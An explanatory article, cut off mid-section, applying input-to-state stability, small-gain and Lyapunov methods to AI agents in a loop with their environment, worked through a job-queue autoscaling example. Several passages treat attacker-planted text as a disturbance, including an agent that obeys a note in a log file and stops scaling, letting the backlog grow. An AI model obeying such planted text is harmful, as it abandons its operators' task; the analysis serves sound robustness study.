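# Stability of AI agents in feedback with their environment: input-to-state stability, small-gain and passivity

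## The agent and its environment as a feedback loop

In a feedback loop, a system's output passes through something else and comes back as its input. For example, a thermostat switches a heater, the heater warms the room, and the room's temperature acts on the thermostat. Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies such loops, including how they respond to disturbances such as an open window or a faulty thermometer. The effect of a disturbance may die out as it travels around the loop, or it may grow with each pass.

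An AI agent that uses tools forms a feedback loop with its environment. Here, an agent is an AI model together with its harness, the software that builds the model's context (the text it receives), carries out its tool calls and stores the results. The environment is everything the agent acts on and reads from, including files, databases, people and other agents. Because the agent reads the results of its own actions, it can make a mistake at one step and take it for a fact at the next. It can also take a false reading for a fact, or a sentence an attacker planted in a file. Control theory has three standard tests for whether a loop keeps such errors bounded: input-to-state stability, the small-gain condition and passivity. All three start by describing the loop as systems with inputs and outputs.

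### One cycle, written as two systems

Suppose an operations team asks an agent to keep a queue of jobs near a set length by choosing how many workers (machines that process jobs) to run. A cycle starts when the harness assembles the context: the team's instructions, a record of earlier steps, and the latest queue length from a monitoring tool, say 2,000 jobs. The model outputs a request for 13 workers. The harness turns the request into a call to a scaling tool, the tool starts three more workers, and the queue begins to shrink. A minute later the monitoring tool returns 1,800. The harness adds that figure to the record, and the next cycle begins.

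Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the agent's half of this cycle in two lines:

a(t) ~ π( · | c(s(t)) )

s(t+1) = C( s(t), a(t), o(t) )

Here s(t) is the agent's state at step t, the full context window plus any stored memory. The harness passes the model a part of it, c(s(t)), and the model π samples an action a(t) from a distribution that depends on that part. The environment returns an observation o(t), and the harness's update rule C incorporates it into the next state. Zhang and colleagues call the harness the controller and the model "open-loop", since the model keeps nothing between calls except what the harness feeds back to it. Most control engineers would use "controller" for whatever turns readings into actions, which here is the model and the harness together.

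The equations for the loop should include the harness. Zhang and colleagues ran three language models under three harnesses on 100 programming tasks. Changing the harness shifted a model's success rate by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model under a fixed harness shifted it by 2.5 to 5. They had chosen models of nearly equal strength and deliberately different harnesses, so the ratio is weak evidence about other pairings. The results do show that one model can behave quite differently in two loops.

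The environment needs equations of its own. For actions and readings that are numbers, they are

x(t+1) = f( x(t), a(t) + v(t) )

o(t) = h( x(t) ) + n(t)

The environment's state x(t) is the information that, together with future inputs, determines how the environment evolves; in the example, it is the true backlog. The agent's output a(t) is the environment's input, and the environment's output o(t) is the agent's input, which closes the loop. The terms v(t) and n(t) are disturbances, inputs that nobody chose as part of the task. A wrong figure from the monitoring tool enters through n. A model error, such as requesting 3 workers instead of 13, enters through v. So does ordinary randomness, since the same context may yield a request for 13 workers on one run and 15 on another. The function h matters because an agent rarely sees the whole state. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026)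 formally defines an agent as receiving only a partial observation of the environment.

We treat the agent and its environment as two connected systems, although together they could count as one closed system with no inputs. The mathematician Eduardo Sontag (2021) points out in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior* that even someone who cares only about the closed system must allow its parts to have inputs and outputs, because otherwise there is no way to define what connecting them means. Separating the two also lets an engineer study the queue without knowing which model will manage it.

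*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes closed-loop agents, which adjust each step to new feedback, from open-loop agents, which fix a whole sequence of actions after a single look at the task. Its open-loop examples include HuggingGPT, an early system that used a language model to plan calls to other models. An open-loop agent cannot amplify its own errors by reading them back, but it also cannot notice them.

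### The backlog example in numbers

Jobs arrive at 1,000 a minute and each worker clears 100 a minute, so ten workers keep pace. The team wants a backlog of 1,000 jobs, which means a wait of about one minute. When the queue grows longer, impatient clients submit some jobs twice: one extra job a minute for every ten jobs above the target, and one fewer for every ten below it. On a reading r the agent sets the number of workers to

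w = 10 + K (r − 1000) / 100

where K is the share of the reported excess that the added workers clear in one minute. With K = 0.3 and a reading of 2,000 this gives the 13 workers of the cycle above.

Write e for the error, the true backlog minus 1,000. Over one minute the excess breeds 0.1e new jobs, and the agent's correction removes K(e + n), where n is the error in the reading. Hence

e(t+1) = (1.1 − K) e(t) − K n(t)

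This is a case of the simplest rule for errors in a loop, e(t+1) = g e(t) + d, with g = 1.1 − K and d = −K n. An unexpected surge of arrivals adds to d. With correct readings and K = 0.3, a backlog of 2,000 falls to 1,800, then 1,640, then 1,512.

In a hypothetical example from Amazon's cloud documentation, *Scaling policy based on Amazon SQS*, ten machines have 1,500 messages waiting, or 150 each. A message takes 0.1 seconds to process and the longest acceptable delay is 10 seconds, so each machine can have at most 100 messages waiting, and the policy adds five machines. This policy is a fixed rule, but language models now do similar work. *ORACL* (2026) uses a language model's step-by-step reasoning to choose how many copies of a service to run, and describes earlier systems, IntentContinuum and KubeIntellect, in which language models monitor signals and coordinate repairs across computing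 clusters. Microsoft runs more than 1,300 of its Azure SRE Agents, which diagnose and respond to faults in cloud services, across its own operations, and credits them with mitigating over 35,000 incidents.

A rule with a single number in it is a fair description of real queues. *Decomposing Predictive Kubernetes Autoscaling for Large Language Model Serving* (2026) used 1,907 recorded transitions to fit a model that predicts how a queue changes from one minute to the next, given its current state. The queue's own history accounted for 64 percent of the variation. Some of the rest is systematic. At the same request rate, inputs 32 times as long made users wait 17 times as long for the first output, and a rule that only counts requests misses this. The formula is less reliable for the agent. A language model may not react in proportion to the reading, or react the same way twice, so K is a stand-in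 for behaviour that would have to be measured.

### Errors that fade, persist and grow

Applying the rule t times multiplies the starting error by g^t, and a constant disturbance d adds d(1 + g + … + g^(t−1)) to the result. The table shows the backlog for three agents, in jobs above the target. In the first pair of columns, the backlog starts 100 jobs above the target and nothing disturbs it. In the second pair, it starts on target and a disturbance adds 10 jobs every minute.

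| g | K | Start at 100, d = 0: after 10 min | after 50 min | Start at 0, d = 10: after 10 min | after 50 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 10.7 | 0.001 | 44.6 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 259 | 11,739 | 159 | 11,639 |

At g = 0.8 the starting error dies out, and the steady disturbance never adds more than 50 jobs to the error. The sum 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … comes to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so a disturbance of at most D jobs a minute leaves an error of at most 5D in the long run. The total error is therefore bounded by a fading share of the starting error plus a lasting term proportional to the disturbance. Input-to-state stability is the general form of this bound. At g = 1 a single error stays as it is, and repeated errors add up linearly. At g = 1.1 an error doubles about every seven minutes, even if the disturbance that caused it lasted only one minute.

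The agent in the bottom row has K = 0, so it runs open-loop, keeping ten workers whatever the reading, and the growth comes entirely from the clients' resubmissions. Feedback can stop this growth, but an agent can also correct too strongly. With K = 2.2 the multiplier g is −1.1, and a backlog 100 jobs too long becomes 110 too short, then 121 too long, as each correction overshoots by more than the last. The absolute value of g therefore has to stay below 1.

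A further trap is delay. An agent with K = 1.1 looks ideal, since g = 0 and one correction removes the whole error. Let its readings be a minute old, though, and the rule becomes

e(t+1) = 1.1 e(t) − 1.1 e(t−1)

After a sudden excess of 100 jobs, the error now runs 110, 11, −109, −132, −25, 117, 157, and the swings keep widening. The agent's rule is unchanged, but the state has grown from one number to two because the present backlog alone no longer determines the next one. Stale readings are also a problem in practice. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) cites a survey of 60 studies of automatic scaling that identifies lagging measurements and slow-acting commands as the dominant unsolved bottlenecks. Agents outside data centres can also receive feedback that is late, uncertain or out of date, according to *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026).

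### Norm, Lipschitz constant, Lyapunov function

The size of an error is obvious when the error is a single number. When it is several numbers, or a history of them, someone has to choose a measure of size, called a norm. The Euclidean norm of a pair of errors 3 and 4 is √(3² + 4²) = 5. For a signal over time, a common choice is the largest absolute value, so disturbances of 10, −50 and 20 jobs have norm 50. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* uses the first norm for the state at an instant and the second for an input over time. The choice hardly matters for a backlog but matters a great deal for text, because two instructions that differ only by the word "not" are close in spelling and opposite in effect.

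A Lipschitz constant limits how sensitive a function is to its input. It is the smallest number L for which |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L |x − y| holds for every pair of inputs x and y. The agent's rule with K = 0.3 has L = 0.003 workers per job, so a reading that is wrong by 100 jobs changes the order by 0.3 workers. With a rule that runs ten workers up to a reading of 1,000 and twenty above it, one extra job at the threshold changes the order by ten workers. If backlogs could take fractional values, no finite L would satisfy the inequality for this second rule. A model that chooses between two courses of action based on a figure in its context may well behave more like the second rule than the first.

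The last of the three tools comes from Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 doctoral dissertation. A Lyapunov function V assigns a non-negative number to each state, like a height, and falls along every path the system can take, so the system must run downhill to its resting point. For e(t+1) = 0.8 e(t), the function V(e) = e² works because each step leaves 0.64 of its previous value. The method doesn't require solving the equations of motion. Willems (2007), in *Dissipative Dynamical Systems*, defines the function more loosely, requiring only that V never rise, and stresses that one can check this from the equations and V alone. This looser condition doesn't prove that the system approaches its resting point. At g = 1, for example, e² never rises, but the error never shrinks.

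### Stable around the wrong answer

People who call an agent stable may mean that its errors stay within bounds, that they shrink, or that the agent ends up where it should. At g = 1, with no disturbance, the error stays bounded but does not shrink, so the first property does not imply the second. The third is separate from both, and stability theory can establish the first two but not the third.

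Suppose the monitoring tool misses 100 jobs, perhaps because one of its counters has failed. Then n = −100, and with K = 0.3 the rule becomes e(t+1) = 0.8 e(t) + 30. The backlog settles at 1,150 from any starting point and returns there after any temporary disturbance. The agent sees 1,050 and has no reason for alarm. A larger K would not help much, because the agent is controlling the faulty reading rather than the actual backlog. The resting error is 100K/(K − 0.1), which exceeds 100 for every K that keeps the loop stable.

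The target can also be wrong. In AWS's *Enhancing auto scaling resilience by tracking worker utilization metrics*, an application takes half a second to shrink each image, and its owners accept a delay of 5 seconds, so they set the scaling policy's target to ten waiting images per worker. Later, half the images are large photographs that take 2 seconds each. The average rises to 1.25 seconds, so ten images per worker now mean a delay of 12.5 seconds, even if the policy holds that number as steadily as before. In another example from the article, a policy tracks processor load, which stays low because the workers are all waiting for a database, while messages accumulate in the queue. The load barely depends on the backlog, so the loop is effectively open (K = 0).

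Writers on language-model agents do not always distinguish these meanings. Zhang and colleagues call a run stable if its expected distance from the set of "goal-consistent states" never increases. That is a sensible way to judge whether an agent gets its work done, but it mixes stability with correctness. If the backlog starts at exactly 1,000 with the faulty counter, the distance from the goal grows from 0 to 150, so the run is unstable by this definition even though the loop damps every error. A run that stays 500 jobs from the target forever counts as stable. Control theory can take the goal into account, and Sontag lists the distance to a target set of states among the outputs one may study, but someone has to supply the right set and readings that show whether the system is in it.

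### Where the three tests came from

The oldest of the modern results describes the parts of a loop only by their inputs and outputs. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, defined a system's gain as the largest ratio of the size of its output to the size of its input, and proved that a loop stays bounded if the gain around it is less than one. The same paper has a theorem about "positive" systems, which later developed into passivity theory. In 1972 Jan Willems published a general theory of dissipative systems, which compares what a system stores with what its surroundings supply. Willems later presented it as the natural extension of Lyapunov functions to systems that interact with their surroundings. Sontag (1989), in *Smooth stabilization implies coprime factorization*, introduced input-to-state stability, a definition of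 bounded response built on Lyapunov's ideas. Sontag describes it as combining features of Lyapunov's approach, which deals with states but not inputs, and Zames's, which deals with inputs and outputs but not states. The combination was needed because a nonlinear system can converge when left alone and still diverge under a modest disturbance.

These results suit machines whose signals are numbers and whose equations an engineer can write down. A neural network that steers a robot meets the first condition but fits the second less well, and a language-model agent fits neither well. Still, *When control meets large language models* (2026) surveys how researchers have begun to treat language models as dynamical systems with states and to apply stability analysis to them. Direct measurements are scarcer. Zhang and colleagues designed a test, which they have not run, that would multiply the numbers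 in an agent's tool results by random factors, with a typical deviation of 1, 5 or 10 percent, and count how often the final output changes. The question is whether neural controllers and language-model agents satisfy the premises of the three tests, and how well those tests predict the measured growth or decay of errors.

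## Input-to-state stability

For the backlog with g = 0.8, the error was at most a shrinking fraction of the starting error plus five times the largest disturbance. That bound came from a linear rule, and few agents or environments are linear. Input-to-state stability (ISS) keeps both terms but allows them to depend nonlinearly on the starting error and the largest disturbance.

### The definition

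Take a system x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) with state x(t) and input u(t). Here u stands for disturbances of every kind, whether wrong readings, wrong actions or surges of work. Choose the zero points so that f(0, 0) = 0, which means that an undisturbed system at its resting point stays there. The system is ISS if there are two functions β and γ such that

|x(t)| ≤ β( |x(0)|, t ) + γ( ‖u‖∞ )

for every starting state x(0), every bounded input sequence u and every step t = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

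The left side is the size of the state at step t, and ‖u‖∞ is the smallest number that |u(t)| never exceeds. The function γ limits the lasting effect of inputs. It must belong to class K∞, meaning it is continuous, zero at zero, strictly increasing and unbounded. The function β limits the fading effect of the starting error and must belong to class KL. At any fixed step, β is continuous, equals zero when the starting error is zero, and increases with that error. For any fixed starting error, it decreases to zero as t grows.

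The same β and γ must work for every initial state and every input. Because γ(0) = 0, a system without input must return to its resting point. If a disturbance fades, so does its effect, since one can apply the bound again from a late step, using only the smaller inputs that remain.

For x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + d(t), the two functions are β(r, t) = 0.8^t r and γ(s) = 5s. Suppose that d never exceeds 1 in size. If the state starts at 20 and d = 1 at every step, the state goes to 17, then 14.6, and approaches 5. After ten steps it is 6.6, and the bound is 7.1. If d alternates between 1 and −1 instead, the state eventually swings between about 0.56 and −0.56. In the long run 5 is the worst case, and many disturbances of the same size leave the state much closer to zero.

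### The Lyapunov condition

Nobody can try every input sequence. An ISS-Lyapunov function replaces that task with one inequality to check for each state and input. It is a continuous function V that lies between two K∞ functions of the state's size, α₁(|x|) ≤ V(x) ≤ α₂(|x|), and satisfies

V( f(x, u) ) − V(x) ≤ −α(|x|) + σ(|u|)

where α and σ are also of class K∞. Unlike an ordinary Lyapunov function, this one may rise, but only by an amount that the current input limits.

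The bound follows quickly when V loses a fixed share of its value at each step, so that V(f(x, u)) ≤ λV(x) + σ(|u|) with λ below 1. Applying this t times gives

V(x(t)) ≤ λ^t V(x(0)) + (1 + λ + … + λ^(t−1)) σ(‖u‖∞)

α₁(|x(t)|) ≤ λ^t α₂(|x(0)|) + σ(‖u‖∞) / (1 − λ)

Inverting α₁ turns this into a bound on |x(t)|. An increasing function of a sum a + b is at most its value at 2a plus its value at 2b, so the bound splits into a β that decays and a γ that depends only on the input. *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows* (Sontag, 2021) proves the general case in a similar way. While the state is large compared with the input, V falls at least as fast as a sequence that decreases to zero. Once V is below a level that depends on the size of the input, it stays below that level. Conversely, every ISS system has such a V, although it may be hard to find.

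With V = x² in the worked example, the next value of V is (0.8x + d)² = 0.64x² + 1.6xd + d². Because 2xd ≤ 0.2x² + 5d², this is at most 0.8x² + 5d². If d is at most 1, V ends up no higher than 5/0.2 = 25, so |x| ends up no higher than 5. The inequality 2xd ≤ 0.4x² + 2.5d² is also true, but for the same system it gives 0.96x² + 3d² and therefore looser limits of 75 on V and 8.7 on |x|.

### Inputs that change how the system reacts

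So far the input has only added to the state. In the following system, written in continuous time with x' for the rate of change of x, it multiplies the state instead:

x' = −x + xu

With u = 0, the state shrinks by a factor of 2.7 in each unit of time. If u stays at 2, the equation becomes x' = x and the state grows by the same factor, so a state of 0.001 grows to 22 after ten units. ISS would require a finite bound γ(2) on the state in the long run, and no such bound exists. The system is therefore stable without input but not ISS. Sontag notes that this is common among bilinear systems, whose equations contain products of state and input.

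In steps of 0.2 time units, the equation is approximately x(t+1) = (0.8 + 0.2u) x(t). Tests without disturbances cannot distinguish this system from 0.8x + d, because the error in both shrinks by a fifth at each step. But when u stays at 2, the error in the first system is multiplied by 1.2 at each step.

Both kinds of disturbance can affect the backlog. A reading that misses 100 jobs adds to the error and shifts the backlog by 150. If the agent instead reads a note in a log file saying that the team wants no more changes to the number of workers, and obeys it, K drops from 0.3 to 0. This adds no jobs to the queue, but it raises g from 0.8 to 1.1, so any existing excess starts to grow. A change in the environment can have the same effect. If a new version of the clients' software resubmits four jobs instead of one for every ten above the target, g also rises from 0.8 to 1.1. A team that has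 tested its agent only against wrong readings has learned very little about either case.

The duration of such an input matters. In x' = −x + xu, holding u = 2 for three time units multiplies the state by about 20, but the state decays to zero if u then returns to zero. Integral ISS, a weaker property, accounts for this by using the accumulated input instead of its peak. A bilinear system has integral ISS exactly when it is stable without input. In discrete time, David Angeli showed that every system that is stable without input has integral ISS, a result Sontag calls very surprising. Integral ISS helps little when the harmful note stays in the agent's memory, because the note's accumulated effect then has no limit.

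An input that fades to zero can still make the state grow without bound. Sontag's example is x' = −x + (x² + 1)u. If u stays at 1, a state that starts at zero becomes infinite after about 2.4 time units. If u instead shrinks towards zero as 1/√(2t + 2), a state that starts at √2 equals √(2t + 2) at time t, so it grows forever. A designer can produce this system accidentally by using feedback that exactly cancels an awkward term and ignoring disturbances. Subtracting a further x in the feedback rule changes the loop to x' = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)d, where d is an error in the action. This loop is ISS, and with d = 1 the state settles at 0.57.

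Sontag proved in 1989 that such a repair always exists for systems in which the action enters linearly, provided that some feedback rule stabilises them. The theorem covers only errors in carrying out the action. In a 2002 survey, Sontag reported that little was known about errors in what the controller reads, outside special cases, and cited a counterexample in which every stabilising rule fails under small sensor errors. Wrong tool results and planted text reach an agent through what it reads, so the theorem does not cover them.

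### Boundedness and local guarantees

In the lecture slides *Introduction to input-to-state stability*, Dashkovskiy (2025) considers a system that converges without input and asks whether, under a bounded input, its state exists for all time, stays bounded, stays small if the input is small, and goes to zero if the input does. A linear system of this kind always has all four properties. A nonlinear one can lack any of them, but input-to-state stability (ISS) guarantees all four.

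Bounded-input bounded-output stability requires much less: a bounded input must never produce an unbounded output. The bound need not shrink with the input, and it may depend forever on where the system started. Angeli, Sontag and Wang (2000), in *Further equivalences and semiglobal versions of integral input to state stability*, give a system that shows the difference:

x₁' = −x₁ (1 − sin x₂)

x₂' = −x₂ + u

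The factor 1 − sin x₂ is never negative, so x₁ never grows, and x₂ never exceeds its starting size plus the largest input. The whole state therefore stays bounded. But if x₂ starts at π/2 and u stays at π/2, then sin x₂ = 1 and x₁ stays at its starting value. That initial error could be ten or a million, so no single value of γ(π/2) can bound the error that remains in every case. Bounded-output stability also misses growth in any part of the state that the output doesn't show. For example, a monitoring tool that never reports more than 5,000 jobs has a bounded output however long the queue becomes.

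Local ISS requires the same bound as ISS, but only for small initial states and small inputs. *Nonconvex, Fully Distributed Optimization based CAV Platooning Control under Nonlinear Vehicle Dynamics* (2021), a paper on columns of automated cars, defines it with two positive limits, requiring the bound to hold whenever |x(0)| ≤ θx and ‖u‖∞ ≤ θu. *Input-to-state stability of nonlinear impulsive systems* (2012) uses a single limit for both.

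The backlog loop is only locally input-to-state stable if the team can afford at most twenty workers. With K = 0.3, the agent reaches that maximum when the excess is 3,333 jobs. Above that level, the ten extra workers still clear only 1,000 jobs a minute, while impatient clients add a tenth of the excess each minute. Without a surge, the excess therefore shrinks if it is below 10,000 and grows if it is above. If the queue starts at most 3,333 jobs above the target and surges stay at or below 666 jobs a minute, the earlier bound with its factor of 5 still holds. A steady surge of 700 jobs a minute eventually pushes even a queue that starts on target past an excess of 10,000, after which it keeps growing even if the surge ends.

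Almost any system that converges without input is locally ISS for some limits, provided that its equations are reasonably smooth. The limits therefore matter more than the label, since a "locally ISS" system may tolerate surges of up to 666 jobs a minute or only up to two.

### Following a trajectory

ISS measures the distance to a fixed resting point. An agent often has to follow something that moves, such as a planned queue length that changes through the day or the path that an expert took. What matters then is the distance between two trajectories of the same system, and the matching property is incremental ISS. In the discrete-time form that *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) uses, it requires a β of class KL and a γ of class K∞ such that

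|x(t) − x̂(t)| ≤ β( |x(0) − x̂(0)|, t ) + γ( ‖u − û‖∞ )

for every pair of starting states x(0) and x̂(0), every pair of input sequences u and û, and every step t.

Suppose that planned inputs of up to 100 drive x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + u(t) along a planned path, and that the actual inputs differ from the plan by at most 1. In the long run, ISS bounds the planned path within 500 of zero and the actual path within 505, so the two could still be 1,005 apart. Incremental ISS bounds the gap between them by 5. In a linear system the gap between two trajectories obeys the same rule as the state, so ISS implies incremental ISS. A nonlinear system can be ISS without being incrementally ISS. For example, x(t+1) = u(t) sin x(t) is ISS because after the first step the state can't exceed the largest input in size. Suppose u is held at 3, and one copy of this system starts at 0 and another at 0.001. Because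 both receive the same input, incremental ISS would require the gap between them to shrink to zero. But the first copy stays at 0, while the second goes to 0.003, 0.009 and 0.027, reaches 1.98 after seven steps, and from then on never comes closer than 0.42 to the first.

One way to think about incremental stability is to treat two copies of the system as one larger system. *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (Tran, Rüffer and Kellett, 2016) uses this view to characterise incremental stability without inputs by a Lyapunov function V(x₁, x₂) of both states, which decreases as the copies approach each other. The paper also shows that trajectories can converge on one another even when all of them are unbounded. For example, in x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + t, the gap between any two trajectories shrinks by a fifth at each step, while every trajectory grows to infinity.

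*Regret Bounds for Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (Boffi, Tu and Slotine, 2020) compares the trajectories of a system under two controllers. One learns an unknown part of the system as it runs, and the other is an ideal controller that already knows that part. Random noise keeps disturbing both trajectories, so neither settles, and the total cost of each grows with the length of the run. The paper bounds the difference in cost by applying the same noise to both and assuming incremental ISS. It proves that, for suitable learning rules, the learning controller's average extra cost per step shrinks towards zero.

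For two policies acting in the same environment, one can treat the difference between their actions as an input to the loop that the second policy runs. Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, do this with a definition that disturbs only one of the two trajectories. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use an exponential form:

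|x(t) − x̂(t)| ≤ C ρ^t |x(0) − x̂(0)| + C Σ ρ^(t−1−k) |u(k) − û(k)|

The sum runs over the steps k before t, with C at least 1 and ρ between 0 and 1. If the inputs never differ by more than 1, the lasting gap is at most C/(1 − ρ), which is again 5 for C = 1 and ρ = 0.8. Their example of such a system is a robot arm whose low-level controller tracks commanded positions.

### What the definition assumes about an agent

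Applying ISS requires specifying the state and measuring its size. The backlog is one number, but the state of a loop around a language-model agent includes the context, the stored memory and every file or database that the agent may read later, and it has no obvious zero. Sontag allows any continuous "size function" that is zero only at the resting point and grows without limit towards infinity or the edge of the permitted region. Switching between such functions changes β and γ but not whether the system is ISS. A team might try counting the false entries in the agent's memory. However, a wrong target for the queue does more harm than a misspelt client name, so the bound for three false entries would have to cover the worst three.

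Inputs also need a size, but a planted sentence has no natural one, and its length is a poor guide. The team could give every planted sentence size 1, which the definition allows, but γ(1) must then bound the effect of the most damaging sentence anyone could write.

The third assumption is that the inputs stay bounded for all time. *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (2023) applies ordinary ISS only to random disturbances with a bounded distribution. With normally distributed noise, no finite ‖u‖∞ covers every run, so the ISS bound is infinite. Rare errors cause a milder version of this problem. If a model makes a gross error once in a thousand steps on average, a run of 5,000 steps has a 99 percent chance of containing at least one. In the system 0.8x + d, the effect of a single error of 1,000 fades to about 12 after twenty further steps, but the ISS bound remains at 5,000 or more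 for the rest of the run. The exponential form gives a tighter bound because it gives older inputs less weight.

The limit is especially doubtful when the inputs are the model's own errors, since these may get worse as the system moves further from familiar states. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues point out that a policy that destabilises the system makes these inputs grow exponentially. The ISS bound still holds in that case, but it grows with them.

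### When the bound is too large to use

ISS requires only that suitable β and γ exist. Sontag presents this as a deliberate choice, made so that ISS still holds after any smooth change of units, including nonlinear ones. In the 2021 paper, Sontag also warns that ISS is "never the whole story", because applications need good estimates of the gains, and finding them takes most of the work. For this reason, Grüne (2002) proposed a variant of ISS that yields numerical stability margins.

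The gap between having an ISS bound and having a useful one is widest in loops that clip their values to a fixed range. The earlier loop x(t+1) = (0.8 + 0.2u) x(t) is not ISS, but it becomes ISS if the harness clips each result to between −1,000 and 1,000 before storing it. It then satisfies the definition with β(r, t) = 0.9^t r and γ(s) = 2,000s. If the input never exceeds 0.5, each step multiplies the state by at most 0.9, so the first term is enough. If the input does exceed 0.5, the second term is more than 1,000, the largest value the harness can store.

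Clipping makes the loop ISS but hardly improves its behavior. With u = 2, an error of 1 still grows by 20 percent a step and reaches the limit of 1,000 after 38 steps. The ISS bound for that input is 4,000, four times the largest value the harness can store. The same thing can happen with a confidence score between 0 and 100 or a context window of fixed length. Both are bounded from the start, so proving that they stay bounded adds no information.

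Clipping also bounds only the quantity it clips. The limit of twenty workers bounds the agent's action, but the backlog can still grow without bound. For a team that can tolerate an excess of 500 jobs and expects surges of up to 50 a minute, the original loop's γ(50) = 250 is a useful guarantee. A loop with γ(50) = 5,000 would also be ISS, but that bound is too large to show that the excess stays within 500 jobs.

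## The small-gain condition

Proving input-to-state stability (ISS) requires equations for the whole loop or a Lyapunov function that covers it. A team often knows less. It may have only an upper bound on how strongly its agent reacts to an error of a given size, and another on how large an error the environment produces from a wrong action of a given size. The small-gain theorem combines these two bounds into one for the whole loop.

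### The theorem for two systems

Let o be the agent's reading and a its action. Let b be the action that reaches the environment and y the environment's true output. All four are departures from planned values. Disturbances enter where the two systems meet:

o = y + n

b = a + v

As before, n is an error in the reading and v an error in the action. Pick any step T, and write ‖o‖ for the largest size that o reaches up to step T, and likewise for the other signals. The agent has finite gain if there are two numbers, a gain γ_A and an offset c_A, such that

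‖a‖ ≤ γ_A ‖o‖ + c_A

for every input and every T. The environment has gain γ_E and offset c_E if ‖y‖ ≤ γ_E ‖b‖ + c_E. The offset covers whatever a system puts out while its input is exactly on plan, for instance because it started away from its resting point.

The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, so

‖o‖ ≤ ‖n‖ + γ_E ‖b‖ + c_E

‖b‖ ≤ ‖v‖ + γ_A ‖o‖ + c_A

Putting the bound on ‖b‖ into the bound on ‖o‖, and moving the term with ‖o‖ to the left, gives

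(1 − γ_A γ_E) ‖o‖ ≤ ‖n‖ + γ_E (‖v‖ + c_A) + c_E

If the loop gain γ_A γ_E is below 1, dividing by 1 − γ_A γ_E bounds the reading, and the same steps bound the action. The right-hand side grows with T only if the disturbances do, so every signal stays bounded for all time when the disturbances are bounded. Zames proved the theorem without assuming that either system is linear or time-invariant.

The derivation also needs other premises. Each half must have a finite gain by itself for every input, including inputs it would never receive in the loop. The bound must hold from the start, not only in the long run. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2007), in *An ISS Small Gain Theorem for General Networks*, construct a system that returns to zero under any bounded input, so its long-run gain is zero. Before it returns, it moves away from zero, and a larger input can move it farther. When two copies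 feed each other, some starting states lead to infinite values within a finite time. Finally, the signals must be finite up to each step T, since otherwise the last inequality would subtract infinity from infinity.

Textbooks usually also require the loop to be well-posed, meaning that each choice of disturbances leads to exactly one set of signals. A loop without delay can violate this. For example, if an agent answers −1 to any reading of zero or more and 1 to any negative reading, and the environment instantly returns the answer as the reading, then no reading equals the answer it produces. An agent that works in steps avoids the problem because the harness computes each step from the one before.

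*Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, July 2026) gives a version of the theorem that does not assume well-posedness, with a proof checked by the proof assistant Lean. The paper describes the closed loop as a relation, the set of all combinations of disturbances and signals that satisfy the loop's equations. The theorem bounds every combination in the set, whether a disturbance has one, several or none. Doll and Shames note that this observation goes back to Zames and others, and that another proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, has had a small-gain theorem since 2017. Lean does not check whether definitions are right, so a slightly wrong one could make a false statement provable. It also cannot check whether a team's measured gains are right.

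The same inequalities bound the difference between two runs of a loop if incremental gains replace the ordinary ones. Zames proved that the closed loop then responds continuously to its inputs. An agent with a threshold, like the earlier rule that jumps from ten workers to twenty, can satisfy the ordinary small-gain condition but fail the incremental one.

### A queue with gains of 0.8 and 0.9

The backlog loop described earlier breaks the first premise because its queue has no finite gain. Impatient clients resubmit jobs, so if the queue is permanently one worker short, the excess backlog grows without limit.

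Suppose instead that half of any excess leaves each minute because clients give up, that a shortfall halves in the same way, and that each worker clears 45 jobs a minute. If x is the excess and b the number of workers beyond the plan, then

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) − 45 b(t)

If the backlog starts at its target and the order is never wrong by more than one worker, the backlog moves at most 45 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 90 jobs from the target. The queue's gain is therefore 0.9 hundred jobs per worker. If the agent orders 0.8 extra workers for every 100 jobs of excess that it reads, the loop gain is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The loop gain has no units, so it would be the same if the team counted single jobs or pairs of workers, as long as both halves of the loop used the same units.

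The theorem now limits the amplification of a reading error to 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.6. If the monitoring tool is never wrong by more than 100 jobs, the agent's reading stays within 357 jobs of the target and the true backlog within 257. The actual loop does much better:

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) − 0.36 (x(t) + n(t)) = 0.14 x(t) − 0.36 n(t)

Its excess never exceeds 42 jobs. If an agent has the sign wrong and removes workers when the queue grows, the multiplier is 0.86 instead of 0.14, and a steady reading error of 100 jobs pushes the excess towards 257, exactly the theorem's limit. Both agents have a gain of 0.8, so a bound based only on gains must also hold for the one with the wrong sign.

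If the agent orders 1.2 workers per 100 jobs, the loop gain is 1.08 and the theorem gives no bound. Errors can grow in a loop with these gains. For example, if the environment returned 0.9 times each action one step later, with a sign that reinforced the error, the error would be multiplied by 1.08 each round and reach about 4.7 times its original size after 20 rounds. In the queue above, however, an agent whose response has the correct sign multiplies the excess by −0.04 each minute, so an excess of 100 jobs becomes a shortfall of 4 after one minute.

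The offset lets the theorem cover rules whose output jumps. An agent that adds ten workers as soon as its reading exceeds the target has no finite gain without an offset, since the smallest excess produces the full ten. With an offset of 10, its gain is 0. The bound on the excess is then 90 × 10 = 900 jobs, even without disturbances. Any agent that can change the number of workers by at most ten satisfies the same inequality, even if it chooses the change at random, so a loop gain of zero guarantees little when the offset is large.

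### Gains that depend on the size of the error

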